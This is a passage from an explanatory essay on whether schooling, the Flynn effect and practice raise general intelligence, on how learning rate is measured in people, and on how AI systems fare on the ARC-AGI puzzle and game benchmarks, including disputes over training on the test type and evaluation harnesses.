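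- **Model C:** Education does not affect *g*, but has direct effects on seven of the ten tests.

In model A, an extra year of education was associated with a rise in *g* equivalent to about 2 IQ points, close to the estimate from changes in the law. All three models can therefore reproduce an overall gain, but they distribute it differently across the tests.

A model with more paths can usually fit the data more closely. Ritchie and colleagues therefore used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises each extra path. Lower values are better.

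| Model | Paths from education | AIC |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 53,515.4 |
| B | 3 | 53,506.2 |
| C | 7 | 53,496.3 |

Model C did best because the gains did not follow the g-loadings. Education had its largest direct effect on story recall, at 0.15 standard deviations for each standard deviation of education (a little over a year). Its effects on six other tests were between 0.06 and 0.12. It had no significant effect on the remaining three, which require people to hold a sequence of digits, letters or positions in mind, although a rise in *g* should have improved those scores too.

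### How strong the evidence against a rise in g is

The AIC gap of 9.9 between models B and C is large by the usual standards. A gap of *d* means roughly that the data support the better model e^(d/2) times as strongly, or about 140 times here. But all three models fitted well in absolute terms, scoring 0.961, 0.963 and 0.966 on a common index where anything above 0.95 counts as good. When Ritchie and colleagues also adjusted each of the ten later scores separately for the score at 11, model C's lead over model B shrank to 1.8. That is a ratio of about 2.4, which is weak evidence for choosing between them.

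As with retesting, no measure of fit can distinguish gains in specific skills alone from a rise in *g* combined with other changes in those skills. But if *g* rose, schooling must also have weakened the specific skills behind the three tests that did not improve, which is unlikely. The case against a rise in *g* therefore depends heavily on those three tests, and a small gain on them could have gone undetected.

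The study was observational, and the participants or their families mostly decided how long they stayed in education. Children who were better with words at 11 than their single test score reflected may have been more likely to stay on, so some of the direct effects could come from early differences rather than from schooling. An imperfect measure of early ability should also make education appear to raise *g*, since abler pupils stayed longer. Model C performed best despite this bias, which strengthens the result a little.

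Years of schooling is a crude measure that leaves out which subjects people studied and how good the teaching was. The long delay between schooling and testing is also a limitation, because education might have raised *g* at age 20 and the gain might have disappeared by 70. Ritchie and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with middle-aged people, and with enough tests to include group factors such as verbal ability.

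### Other studies of the same question

According to Lövdén and colleagues, studies that compare effects on *g* with effects on narrower abilities have generally found stronger evidence for effects on the narrower ones. Earlier work on the same Scottish group found no link between education and either reaction time or inspection time. Another study followed schoolchildren and found that the quality of their school affected their mathematics and English scores but not their reasoning, working memory or speed.

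Raising the school-leaving age in England and Wales from 15 to 16 in 1972 also had uneven effects. *Does Schooling Have Lasting Effects on Cognitive Function?* (Gorman, 2023) compared people subject to the old and new leaving ages when they were 48 to 60. Staying until 16 improved memory by about 0.4 standard deviations, but there was little evidence of any effect on verbal fluency or numerical ability. Gorman calls the outcome working memory, but the survey tested word recall, which is closer to the story recall that improved most in Scotland than to the three Scottish tests that did not improve. The estimates are imprecise, and in some versions of the analysis the memory gain was significant only at the 10% level.

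In a 2018 study that Gorman reviews, Davies and colleagues examined the same reform and found a small gain on 13 logic puzzles. This is evidence that the benefits of schooling extend beyond what teachers cover directly. However, the participants were volunteers who were healthier and better off than the general population, which could have distorted the result.

Lövdén and colleagues point out that how to interpret these findings depends on what *g* is. If it is a single cause of test scores, the evidence suggests that schooling does not change it directly. If the tests correlate because growth in one ability promotes growth in others, as in mutualism, schooling can act only on particular abilities, so studies should find no direct effect on *g*.

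Mutualism could also explain why schooling does so much more than memory training. In the earlier example with 16 abilities, raising the limit of one ability by 0.1 raised that ability by 0.11 and each of the others by 0.02. If schooling raised all 16 limits by 0.1, the same equation gives a gain of 0.4 in every ability, because each benefits from the gains in the other 15. The model is idealised, and real schooling does not train all abilities equally. But the calculation means that the failure of gains from narrow training to spread to other abilities is poor evidence about the effect of a broad education.

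### The Flynn effect

Average scores on intelligence tests rose through most of the twentieth century in many countries. The rise is called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, who documented it in *Massive IQ Gains in 14 Nations* (1987). A common estimate is 3 IQ points a decade, though the rate varies. Brinch and Galloway found about 2 points a decade among the Norwegian men they studied, and *Differences and secular trends in childhood IQ trajectories in Guatemala City* reports about 1.4 among 11-year-olds.

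Test publishers regularly reset the average to 100, which hides the rise. At 3 points a decade, an average person in 1900 would score about 70 by the standards of 2000, close to the usual threshold for intellectual disability. Flynn did not believe that half of his grandparents' generation were near that threshold, so he concluded that the tests could not be measuring intelligence the same way over such a long period.

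More schooling probably accounts for part of the rise. Brinch and Galloway credit the Norwegian reform with over a third of the 1.6 points that men gained between the 1950 and 1958 birth years. That seems slightly too high, because about a quarter of the men lived in places where the reform came too early or too late to contribute to the gain. Allowing for them reduces the reform's contribution from 0.6 points to about 0.45, or 28% of the rise.

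### Why a rise in g does not explain it

The gains differed widely between tests. According to Flynn's figures, American children gained about 24 points between 1947 and 2002 on Similarities, in which they say what two things have in common, but only about 2 to 4 on vocabulary, arithmetic and general knowledge. Vocabulary and Similarities both have high g-loadings, so a rise in *g* should have raised them by similar amounts. *g* may still have risen by less than the Similarities gain suggests. The rise could even be larger than the arithmetic scores suggest if children in 2002 practiced arithmetic less and their specific skill had declined.

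Wicherts and colleagues (2004) tested the idea formally in *Are Intelligence Tests Measurement Invariant over Time?* by comparing earlier and later groups in five datasets from the Netherlands, Denmark and Estonia. Measurement invariance failed in all five, so a rise in the underlying abilities cannot fully explain the score gains, though it could explain part of them.

Evidence on whether score gains are related to tests' *g*-loadings is mixed. In a 2013 meta-analysis that Ritchie and colleagues cite, te Nijenhuis and van der Flier concluded that gains tend to be larger on tests with lower loadings. Colom and colleagues had reported the opposite for a set of Spanish tests in 2001. Neither result is conclusive, because these studies used the method of correlated vectors, which can give a negative correlation between loadings and gains even when *g* has risen. Raven's matrices are among the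 most *g*-loaded tests and also show some of the largest gains, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a high loading means resistance to learning. *More Than “Just 1 g”?* (Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues, 2026) attributes large gains on certain fluid tests to the tests' dependence on rules. People can solve more of these problems once suitable strategies become common in their culture.

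The rise has since stopped or reversed in several countries. In Norway, scores fell among men born after the mid-1970s. Bratsberg and Rogeberg reported in 2018 that both the rise and the fall appear between brothers, so a change in which families have more children cannot be the main cause. Something in the environment must have changed, but the reversal could involve *g*, specific skills or both.

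### Learned habits of thought

Flynn attributed the rising scores to people having learned to think more abstractly. Asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, a child in 1900 might have said that people use dogs to hunt rabbits. A modern child is more likely to say that both are mammals, which earns full marks. The first child may know just as much about both animals, but is less used to sorting things into scientific categories. Flynn thought schooling, technical work and new kinds of leisure had also made people more willing to reason about hypothetical situations and about symbols with no practical meaning, as matrix puzzles require.

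Such habits are far broader than S.F.'s method for remembering digits, because they can help with a science lesson or an unfamiliar computer program as well as with several kinds of test. But they did little for vocabulary or arithmetic scores, so they are narrower than *g*. They fit neither *g* nor test-specific skill well, and are probably closest to a group factor shared by tests of abstract reasoning.

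Knowledge of scientific categories and a general habit of looking for abstract rules may count as intelligence, depending on the definition. Humphreys would count both, because he included all acquired intellectual skills. Chollet would treat the knowledge as part of what a person brings to the test, and would advise against comparing generations that start with such different knowledge. His position on the habit is less clear, because he regards strategies for learning as part of intelligence.

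A more practical test, based on Gulliksen's standard for coaching, is whether people's intellectual work has improved along with their scores. Flynn believed it had in some areas, such as science and technical jobs. This is hard to check because work, technology and schools all changed over the same period. Even for gains from schooling, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no study that had tested whether the extra IQ points themselves lead to better health or performance at work. Lövdén and colleagues note that education lengthens people's lives, but it could do so through income or occupation rather than the abilities the tests measure.

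Like practice, these habits have little effect on how a test ranks people who share them, such as children in the same class, but they could explain much of the difference between those children's scores and their great-grandparents'.

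## Studies that measure human learning directly

If intelligence is the ability to learn, as Chollet and others have proposed, people with high test scores should improve faster when they practise something new. The American psychologist Herbert Woodrow examined this idea in *The Ability to Learn* (1946) and found that people's gains from practice correlated only weakly with their intelligence scores. Gains on different tasks also correlated weakly with each other, so someone who improved a lot at one task was not much more likely than anyone else to improve a lot at another.

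Woodrow measured learning by the gain from practice, which is much noisier than an ordinary test score. So although these results seem to show that there is no general ability to learn, and therefore none that is the same as intelligence, they may not rule one out.

### The trouble with gain scores

A gain score is the last score minus the first. Both scores contain chance error, and subtracting one from the other keeps the error from both while removing most of what they have in common. A test's reliability is the share of the variance in its scores that is not chance error. Suppose the first and last tests both have a reliability of 0.8, correlate at 0.7 and have a variance of 1. Then

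variance of the gains = 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.7 = 0.6

variance from chance error = 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4

reliability of the gains = (0.6 − 0.4) / 0.6 = 0.33

Two fairly good tests therefore produce a gain score that is two-thirds noise, and noise weakens correlations. If people's true gains correlated at 0.5 with their intelligence, a researcher using an intelligence test with a reliability of 0.9 would observe

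0.5 × √(0.33 × 0.9) = 0.27

A true correlation of 0.5 between gains on two different tasks would appear as only 0.17, so Woodrow's results are compatible with a moderately general ability to learn.

Gains can also mislead even when the tests contain no error. If intelligence correlates at 0.5 with both the first score and the last, and the spread of scores stays the same, its correlation with the gain is zero. More intelligent people started ahead and stayed equally far ahead, but they may have learned a lot in the first few minutes, before anyone recorded a score.

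One remedy is to record performance many times and estimate how much it improves with each attempt. *Does Student Learning Rate Depend on Feedback Type and Prior Knowledge?* calls this the learning rate and distinguishes it from the learning gain, the total improvement over a period of instruction.

### Ackerman's three phases

In 1988 the psychologist Phillip Ackerman proposed that different abilities matter at different points in practice. When a task is new, a person has to understand the rules and work out a strategy, which takes attention and draws on general ability. As the strategy becomes familiar, performance depends more on perceptual speed, which is how quickly someone can find and compare simple symbols. Eventually the task needs hardly any thought, and the remaining differences in performance come mostly from how fast people can react and move.

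On this account, general ability stays important if a task is inconsistent, meaning that the same thing does not always call for the same response. Typing is consistent because each letter is always on the same key. A search game is inconsistent if the words to look for in one round are the words to ignore in the next, so players have to keep paying attention however long they practise.

In the simpler of two experiments described in *Individual Differences in Learning and Cognitive Abilities* (Ackerman, 1989), 100 students pressed number keys in response to two-letter codes, such as MM for the middle key of the middle row. Over 810 trials, their average response time fell from 1.25 to 0.73 seconds. As the students practiced, their performance correlated less with general ability and more with speed on plain reaction-time tests.

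In the other experiment, 65 students spent three hours on an air traffic control simulation. They moved planes down through a holding pattern and landed them under rules about fuel, runway length and weather, which changed about twice a minute. Their average response time to a change in the wind fell from 16.2 seconds to 5.1, and the correlation between response time and reasoning ability also fell.

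The air traffic results also show why raw gains mislead. The standard deviation of the response times shrank from 9.2 seconds to 2.1. When the spread falls this much, the number of seconds by which students improve must correlate at 0.97 or more with their starting times, regardless of the order in which they finish. Good reasoners tended to start faster and had less room to improve, so a study of gains alone would make them look like poor learners.

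The evidence for the full theory is weaker than Ackerman suggested. Hambrick (1998) summarises the eight experiments in the 1988 paper and accepts that general ability became less important with practice in six of them. The air traffic experiment was not among the six because its decline was not statistically significant. The role of perceptual speed changed significantly in only three experiments, and not clearly in the way Ackerman had predicted. In the search tasks, general ability mattered more at first in the inconsistent version, but its influence then fell at about the same rate in both versions.

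In *Ability determinants of complex skill acquisition*, people trained on a complex task alone or in pairs, and cognitive ability correlated more strongly with performance as training went on. This matched the study's prediction, which was based on an extension of Ackerman's theory.

General ability seems to help people learn complex skills. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, a review of research on expertise, concludes that people with higher general ability learn them more quickly. In one study it describes, people with little or no musical experience learned a simple piano piece, and a general intelligence factor explained about 30% of the variance in how fast they learned. That is a correlation of about 0.55, far higher than Woodrow's results would suggest.

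### Learning arbitrary pairs

Researchers can avoid the problem of different starting points by teaching something nobody could already know. In one task, the word "lie" goes with "fan" under the letter A, with "rim" under B and with "day" under C. People study a list of such combinations and then take a test on it. They do this four times, and their score is the total number of correct answers. Because the combinations are arbitrary, even the first test measures learning, so researchers don't have to subtract one noisy score from another.

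Associative learning is the ability to learn and recall links between items. Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues (2009), in *Associative learning predicts intelligence above and beyond working memory and processing speed*, found that it predicted part of intelligence that the other two measures did not. Working memory also predicted part of intelligence that associative learning did not, so associative learning cannot fully account for *g*. Tamez, Myerson and Hale, in *Contributions of associative learning to age and individual differences in fluid intelligence*, tested adults aged 30 to 80. Their data fitted a model in which working memory affects fluid intelligence through associative learning, but also fitted a model that arranged the causes differently.

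PsyPost's *Reasoning and memory skills build on each other in growing children* describes a three-year study of pupils that bears on the direction of cause. Children who did better than their own usual level in associative learning one year tended to gain more than expected in fluid intelligence the next, and the reverse was equally true. Mutualism predicts this pattern, which is easier to explain with two abilities that support each other than with a single ability under two names.

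Implicit learning is less closely related to intelligence test scores than associative learning is. In implicit learning, people can pick up a hidden pattern in a sequence without noticing it, and they respond faster and faster to what usually comes next.

### Twenty-seven sets of data from educational software

Laboratory tasks last a few hours at most, whereas educational software can record every answer a student gives over weeks. *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1.3 million such answers by 6,946 students, from late primary school to college, in 27 datasets from mathematics, science and language courses. The researchers had hoped to identify fast learners and find out what made them fast.

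They divided each subject into small skills called knowledge components. Working out 2 × 8 − 30, for example, takes two steps, a multiplication and a subtraction. A student who simply works from left to right gets it right, but 30 − 2 × 8 also requires knowing that multiplication comes first, so the researchers could treat that as a separate component. For each attempt, their model predicts the log odds of a correct answer, which is the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

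log odds = (θ + θᵢ + βₖ) + (δ + δᵢ + γₖ) × T

- θ is the average starting level. θᵢ is how far student *i* starts above or below it, and βₖ is how easy component *k* is.
- δ is the average learning rate. δᵢ is how much faster or slower student *i* learns, and γₖ is the same for component *k*.
- T is the number of times the student has already practised that component.

A typical student began at about 65% correct, even after a lecture or reading. Each attempt added about 2.5 percentage points, and a typical student needed about seven attempts to reach 80%, which the researchers counted as mastery. The table gives median results for students at the 25th and 75th percentiles of each ranking. The attempt counts in the middle columns assume everyone learns at the average rate, and those in the last column assume everyone starts at the average level.

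| Position in the ranking | Correct at the start | Attempts to reach 80%, ranked by starting level | Attempts to reach 80%, ranked by learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 55% | 13.1 | 7.9 |
| 75th percentile | 75% | 3.7 | 6.9 |

Koedinger and colleagues found that students who started poorly needed about nine extra attempts, while students who learned slowly needed only one. They concluded that gaps in achievement come from differences in opportunities to learn.

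They also checked whether the model was unable to detect differences in rate. Learning rates varied about seven times as much between knowledge components as between students. When the researchers simulated students with very different rates, the model detected the differences. The results changed little when they considered only hard components or only easy ones.

Later studies found the same pattern. *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, by Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, found it in data from more than 15,000 students across six mathematics topics. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not*, which covers 612,000 interactions with college chemistry software, found that students' mathematical preparation was strongly related to where they started but hardly at all to how fast they improved.

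The model contains no intelligence scores, so it does not directly measure how learning rate relates to *g*. Even small differences in learning rate could correlate strongly with *g*.

The software also did much of what people otherwise have to do for themselves. It gave immediate feedback and hints, and made sure students entered or saw the right answer before moving on. Repeatedly practising one small component is close to what Ackerman called a consistent task, in which general ability should soon matter less. Koedinger and colleagues claim only that students learn at similar rates in favourable conditions like these.

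Learning rates varied more in the language courses, and most in one that taught Chinese vocabulary, where the rates of the middle half of students spanned 0.102 log odds per attempt, compared with 0.018 in a typical dataset. Koedinger said in KQED's *A group of scientists set out to study quick learners* that students of mathematics and science may be able to make up for a weaker memory with other strategies, such as recognising patterns. Learning vocabulary is also similar to learning arbitrary pairs, which Kaufman and colleagues linked to intelligence.

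### Scaling and the first lesson

Whether two students learn at the same rate depends partly on the scale used to measure their performance. A student who goes from 50% to 60% correct and one who goes from 90% to 93% have both gained about 0.4 log odds, although the first gained 10 percentage points and the second only 3. Log odds are a sensible choice because the last few errors are usually the hardest to remove, but another scale could rank the students' learning rates differently.

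In *Critique of Paper*, Skycak disputes that the rates are similar. In percentage points, students at the 75th percentile improved 1.5 times as fast as those at the 25th (2.56 versus 1.70 points per attempt). Skycak gives a ratio of 2 in log odds, but this is hard to reconcile with the published medians, because a spread of 0.018 around a typical rate of 0.09 gives a ratio of only about 1.2.

Skycak's other, more serious objection is that the starting level includes whatever students learned from the lesson they had before practising. One student may understand the lesson at once, start at 75% and reach 80% after three or four attempts. A classmate with the same background may start at 55% and need 13 attempts to get there. The model gives the first student a learning rate of 0.08 and the second a rate of 0.09, although most people would say that the first learned faster.

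Skycak, for example, describes tutoring a gifted boy who got the top mark on a calculus exam after about 400 problems, while a class that had done about 4,000 averaged 3.6 out of 5. One boy with a private tutor is weak evidence, but the objection does not depend on this case.

Koedinger and colleagues attribute the different starting levels to earlier practice, such as talking about fractions while making pancakes at home. They cite research on mentally rotating shapes, in which children's and adults' learning curves match if adults have had about 2,000 more opportunities to practise. This makes their explanation plausible, but learning quickly from the lesson would also raise the starting level. Distinguishing the two would require a test before the lesson as well as after it.

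### How much practice the model includes

How long students practise also depends on both the students and the software. Many programs move students on once they have mastered a skill, so quick learners leave short records and students who struggle may leave very long ones. People usually improve fast at first and more slowly later. A straight line fitted to one student's first five attempts will therefore usually be steeper than a line fitted to another student's 300, even if the first student is no better at learning.

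In *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026) refitted the model to 26 of the 27 datasets and reproduced the original results. They then kept only each student's first ten attempts at each skill, which they could do for 20 datasets. The estimated spread in starting levels hardly changed, but the estimated spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118%.

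For nine datasets they could also analyse short records (up to ten attempts) and long ones separately. In one geometry course, the short records gave a standard deviation of 0.67 for starting level and 0.095 for learning rate. After seven attempts, the differences in rate alone would produce a spread of

7 × 0.095 = 0.67

which is as large as the spread at the start. The same calculation for all nine datasets gives a median of about two-thirds of the starting spread for short records, and only about a fifth for long ones. Students still differed more in where they started in seven of the nine, but "astonishingly similar" is no longer a good description of their learning rates.

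The short records may exaggerate the differences. If a program stops after a run of correct answers, a student who guesses well leaves a short record that ends in success and looks like fast learning. Lee and colleagues say that the size of the true spread remains an open question. The replications do not settle it, because they used the same model on the same kind of data.

### Dynamic testing

In dynamic testing, an examiner tests people, teaches them how to solve the kind of problem on the test, and then tests them again. In another version, the examiner offers increasingly explicit hints after each mistake and counts how many a person needs. The idea goes back to the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who argued in the 1930s that two children with the same test score may differ greatly in what they can do with help.

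The approach is useful mainly when people have had unequal chances to learn. A child who has never seen a matrix puzzle may fail the first test but do well after ten minutes of teaching. The second score is then a better guide to what that child could learn at school. Giving everyone the same short lesson has much the same purpose as giving language models equal fine-tuning.

Gain scores are just as noisy here as in Woodrow's experiments, but the second test can still improve prediction. If the two tests have the same spread and correlate at 0.7, and later school marks correlate at 0.5 with the first test and 0.6 with the second, then the gain correlates at only 0.13 with marks. The first test alone accounts for 25% of the variation in marks, the second alone for 36%, and the two together for 37%. An examiner may therefore do better to use the score after teaching than to calculate a gain.

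In practice the benefit has been smaller and less consistent. Caffrey, Fuchs and Fuchs (2008), in *The Predictive Validity of Dynamic Assessment*, reviewed 24 studies and found that dynamic and ordinary tests predicted achievement about equally well overall. Dynamic tests predicted achievement better for pupils with disabilities, and when the examiner taught every child the same way instead of adapting the teaching to each child's answers. Adapting the teaching may benefit the child, but it makes scores harder to compare.

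As in training experiments, researchers need a control group that takes both tests without the lesson, because two test scores may predict better than one even without teaching in between.

### Whether g and learning rate are one thing

*g* and learning rate could be identical despite correlating at only 0.55 in the piano study. If the measure of learning rate was as noisy as the gain scores in the earlier example, a true correlation of 1 would produce an observed correlation of about 0.55. The evidence against identity comes from comparing kinds of learning. If there were a single learning rate, it should apply to word pairs, hidden sequences and algebra, and learning each of them should be about equally related to *g*. But associative learning is more closely related to *g* than implicit learning is, and when students use well-designed software, their learning rates differ much less from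 one another in mathematics than in vocabulary.

*g* is therefore better understood as one influence on how fast people learn. It probably matters most when they have to work out what a new and complex task requires, and less when a teacher or program has already broken the task into small steps. An employer who wants to know which of two people would be better after training could teach both a small part of the job and test them on it.

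## Tests of AI systems on unfamiliar tasks

Measuring how well an AI model learns also requires tasks that are new to it, and Chollet has made the most sustained attempt to create them. He published the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019, together with his definition of intelligence as efficient skill acquisition. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, has since released two harder versions. AI systems now do well on all three, but it is still partly unclear how much of this comes from learning each new task and how much from practice on similar ones.

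### The grid puzzles

Each puzzle in the first two versions consists of a few pairs of coloured grids and one grid without a partner. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and produce the missing grid.

Suppose a puzzle shows three pairs of grids. In one pair, the first grid has two green outlines on a black background, one closed and one with a gap. The second grid is the same, except that yellow fills the closed outline. The other two pairs follow the same rule with outlines of other shapes and sizes. The last grid has five outlines, three of them closed. Most people would fill those three with yellow without being told the rule.

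Chollet designed the puzzles to resist memorisation. Each puzzle gives only a handful of examples, too few for a system that needs thousands to learn a pattern. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answer to one does not solve another. The puzzles contain no words or facts about the world and rely only on basic ideas that people and AI systems should both have, such as objects and simple geometry. Official scores come from puzzles that the foundation keeps private.

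People need about 30 seconds for an average puzzle in version 1 and about 300 seconds in version 2, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). The puzzles in version 2 take longer because they combine several rules or apply them in sequence. More than 400 people without special training tried them, which let the foundation check that people could solve every one.

### Scores on the first two versions

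The first competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winning program solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying vast numbers of combinations of hand-coded operations. Language models did much worse. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), noted that their scores rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, a period in which they improved greatly on most other tests.

Two methods then raised scores quickly. In the 2024 competition, a system reached 53.5% through test-time training, which adjusts a model's parameters on the examples in a new puzzle before the model answers. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Chollet said that no earlier GPT model had shown such an ability to adapt to new tasks. But OpenAI had trained this o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and the foundation had not yet tested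 a version without that practice, so nobody outside OpenAI could say how much of the score came from it. OpenAI broke no rule, since the puzzles were made public for developers to train on.

Version 2 came out in March 2025, and the best of 1,455 teams in that year's competition scored 24.03%. The winners used a fairly small model with 4 billion parameters, extra practice puzzles they had generated, and test-time training. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports, from results the foundation released on 4 December, that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition with 91.25%. Four teams passed 85%, the foundation's target for its grand prize.

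Competition systems run without internet access on limited hardware, so they can't send the puzzles to a large commercial model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard. Several copies of an openly available model write and test programs that turn the first grid of each pair into the second. Another stage inspects and revises the answers. The system checks its programs against the examples much as a person would check ideas, but its developer had months to prepare it for this kind of puzzle.

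### Practice that covers a whole type of puzzle

Leaked answers probably do not explain high scores on private puzzles, but *ARC-AGI-3* describes how practice can still undermine the test. A developer asks a model to invent and solve puzzles in the same style. A program checks the solutions, and the model trains on the reasoning that led to the correct ones. The developer repeats this until the model has practised on millions of puzzles. The model will not have seen the private puzzles, but it will probably have solved very similar ones.

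Suppose every puzzle combines three ideas from a stock of 100, such as symmetry, counting and filling closed shapes, which gives 161,700 possible combinations. If a developer generates a million puzzles at random, each combination appears about six times on average, and about 1 in 500 never appears. If every puzzle instead combines five ideas, there are about 75 million combinations, and a million puzzles cover little more than 1% of them. Puzzles that combine more ideas are therefore much harder to cover, although a model that has practised all the simpler combinations has still had a lot of relevant practice.

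This is training on the test task, not contamination, and hiding the test puzzles does not prevent it. The foundation believes this has happened with the leading models on versions 1 and 2, deliberately or by accident.

The published evidence is a line from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. A model receives each grid as a table of digits, and the foundation's instructions did not mention ARC-AGI or explain which colour each digit stands for. Gemini still wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which matches ARC-AGI's colour code. Someone who picked two different colours at random from the ten in the code would get both right about once in 90 attempts.

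So Gemini's training data almost certainly included ARC-AGI material, and the model recognised the type of test from a table of digits. But public puzzles, and programs and articles about them, had been online for years, and Gemini could have learned the colour code from those without training on any generated puzzles. The line also doesn't show how much the training raised its score. Google could find out by training two copies of a model, one with ARC-like puzzles and one without, but outsiders can't run that comparison.

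### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player has to find out what the keys do and how to win by experimenting, then settle on a goal and plan a way to reach it. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help.

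A game has several levels. The first is easy and teaches the player. In one public game, pressing keys at random wins the first level about once in 355 attempts. Later levels combine what the player has learned, and the foundation allows random play to win at most once in 10,000 attempts.

The foundation's designers avoid letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also try to make every game different from existing video games and from each other. To check that two of their games differ enough, they ask whether one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. For example, if each game needs a 300-line program, but a single program of 300 lines or fewer can solve both, the games are probably too similar.

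This check resembles Chollet's use of program length to measure what a system already knows. However, it compares the foundation's games only with one another, so it can't detect whether a developer has privately generated thousands of similar games.

As a further precaution, only 25 of the 135 games are public, whereas the second version had about ten public puzzles for each private one. Another 55 games are for testing commercial models, whose developers could in principle see the games when the foundation sends them to the developers' servers. The last 55 are for the competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately use different mechanics.

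The foundation reports that people can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation considered a game for inclusion if at least two of them finished every level. So some people can finish each game without training, but an average person would not finish them all.

### The action-efficiency score

The score depends on how many actions a player needs, compared with people who are also playing the game for the first time. For one level,

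score = (human actions / model's actions)²

The human figure is roughly the median number of actions among the people who finished that level. If that figure is 10 and the model needs 20 actions, the score is (10/20)² = 0.25, or 25%. In practice the foundation stops a model after about five times the human number, so the lowest score for a completed level is about 4%. A model can score slightly above 100% on a level by beating the human figure, but not on a whole game.

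Later levels count more toward a game's score. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5. A model that completes the first three levels as efficiently as people and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40% on that game. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can reason for any length of time between moves, and plans it rejects are not penalised. The foundation chose this measure because it penalises blind trial and error and allows direct comparison between people and machines.

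Squaring exaggerates differences in how many actions models use. If two models complete every level and one uses twice as many actions as the other, it scores a quarter as high. The same score can also have different causes. A model could score 62.7% by using 26% more actions than people on every level, or by playing most levels well and failing some of the later ones.

The human standard is also fairly demanding, because the figure for each level excludes people who got stuck on it. OpenAI estimated from the game records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

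### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

When the foundation released the games, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the leading models, at 0.50%. The models failed most levels. Slowness alone cannot explain such a low score, because a model that finished every level just before the cut-off would get about 4%.

The foundation later studied 160 runs by two slightly newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which also scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common failures. The models often saw what a single action did but did not work out the general rule. Sometimes they mistook the game for another game from their training data. Even after winning a level, they could not always use what had worked there on the next.

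Scores then rose rapidly. The table gives results on private games for two kinds of harness, the software that gives a model memory, tools and instructions during a test. The standard harness is the same for every model. A provider adapter uses memory features provided by the model's developer.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
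| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | By December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | By December | 81.2% | – |

Some news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that these results used different harnesses and that the fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%. That is still an eightfold rise, but because the score squares efficiency, efficiency could have risen less than threefold if both models had finished every level.

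ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It also reports that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the game and plan moves. Astra would not need such notes to replay a stored solution, so this is some evidence that it was learning during the game.

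The test now has little room to measure further improvement. With adapters, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra score 0.1 points apart, but any real difference between them could be much larger. Faisal says the foundation is planning a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas.

### The dispute over the harness

The foundation originally wanted no special software in official tests. In March it gave every model the same short instructions and no tools, and on each new turn it showed the model its previous reply. It argued that a generally intelligent system should not need help designed for the task.

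The foundation had good reason to be suspicious of help from software harnesses. A team at Duke University built one after studying three of the public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0.0% on another. The foundation also released a harness that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying the moves of human players, which requires no ability from the model.

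In July, OpenAI raised a different problem with the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and kept only the moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A 64 by 64 grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the history could hold at most about 42 grids, and late in a long game the model could no longer see how it had begun.

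OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories instead of cutting them. With these two changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI uses both settings in its ordinary products and had trained its models to work with them.

Chollet largely accepted this argument. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as saying that general settings are fair if developers did not create them for the test and all customers can use them. He thought different settings might make comparisons between companies unfair, but found this acceptable if reports clearly stated the settings and the cost. From September the foundation published both kinds of score for Astra.

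Constantin's headline says that Astra's 99.9% came from the harness and not the model. The best evidence is that Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's adapter and its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored with maximum effort in the standard harness. Good memory evidently helped Astra more than extra reasoning before each move.

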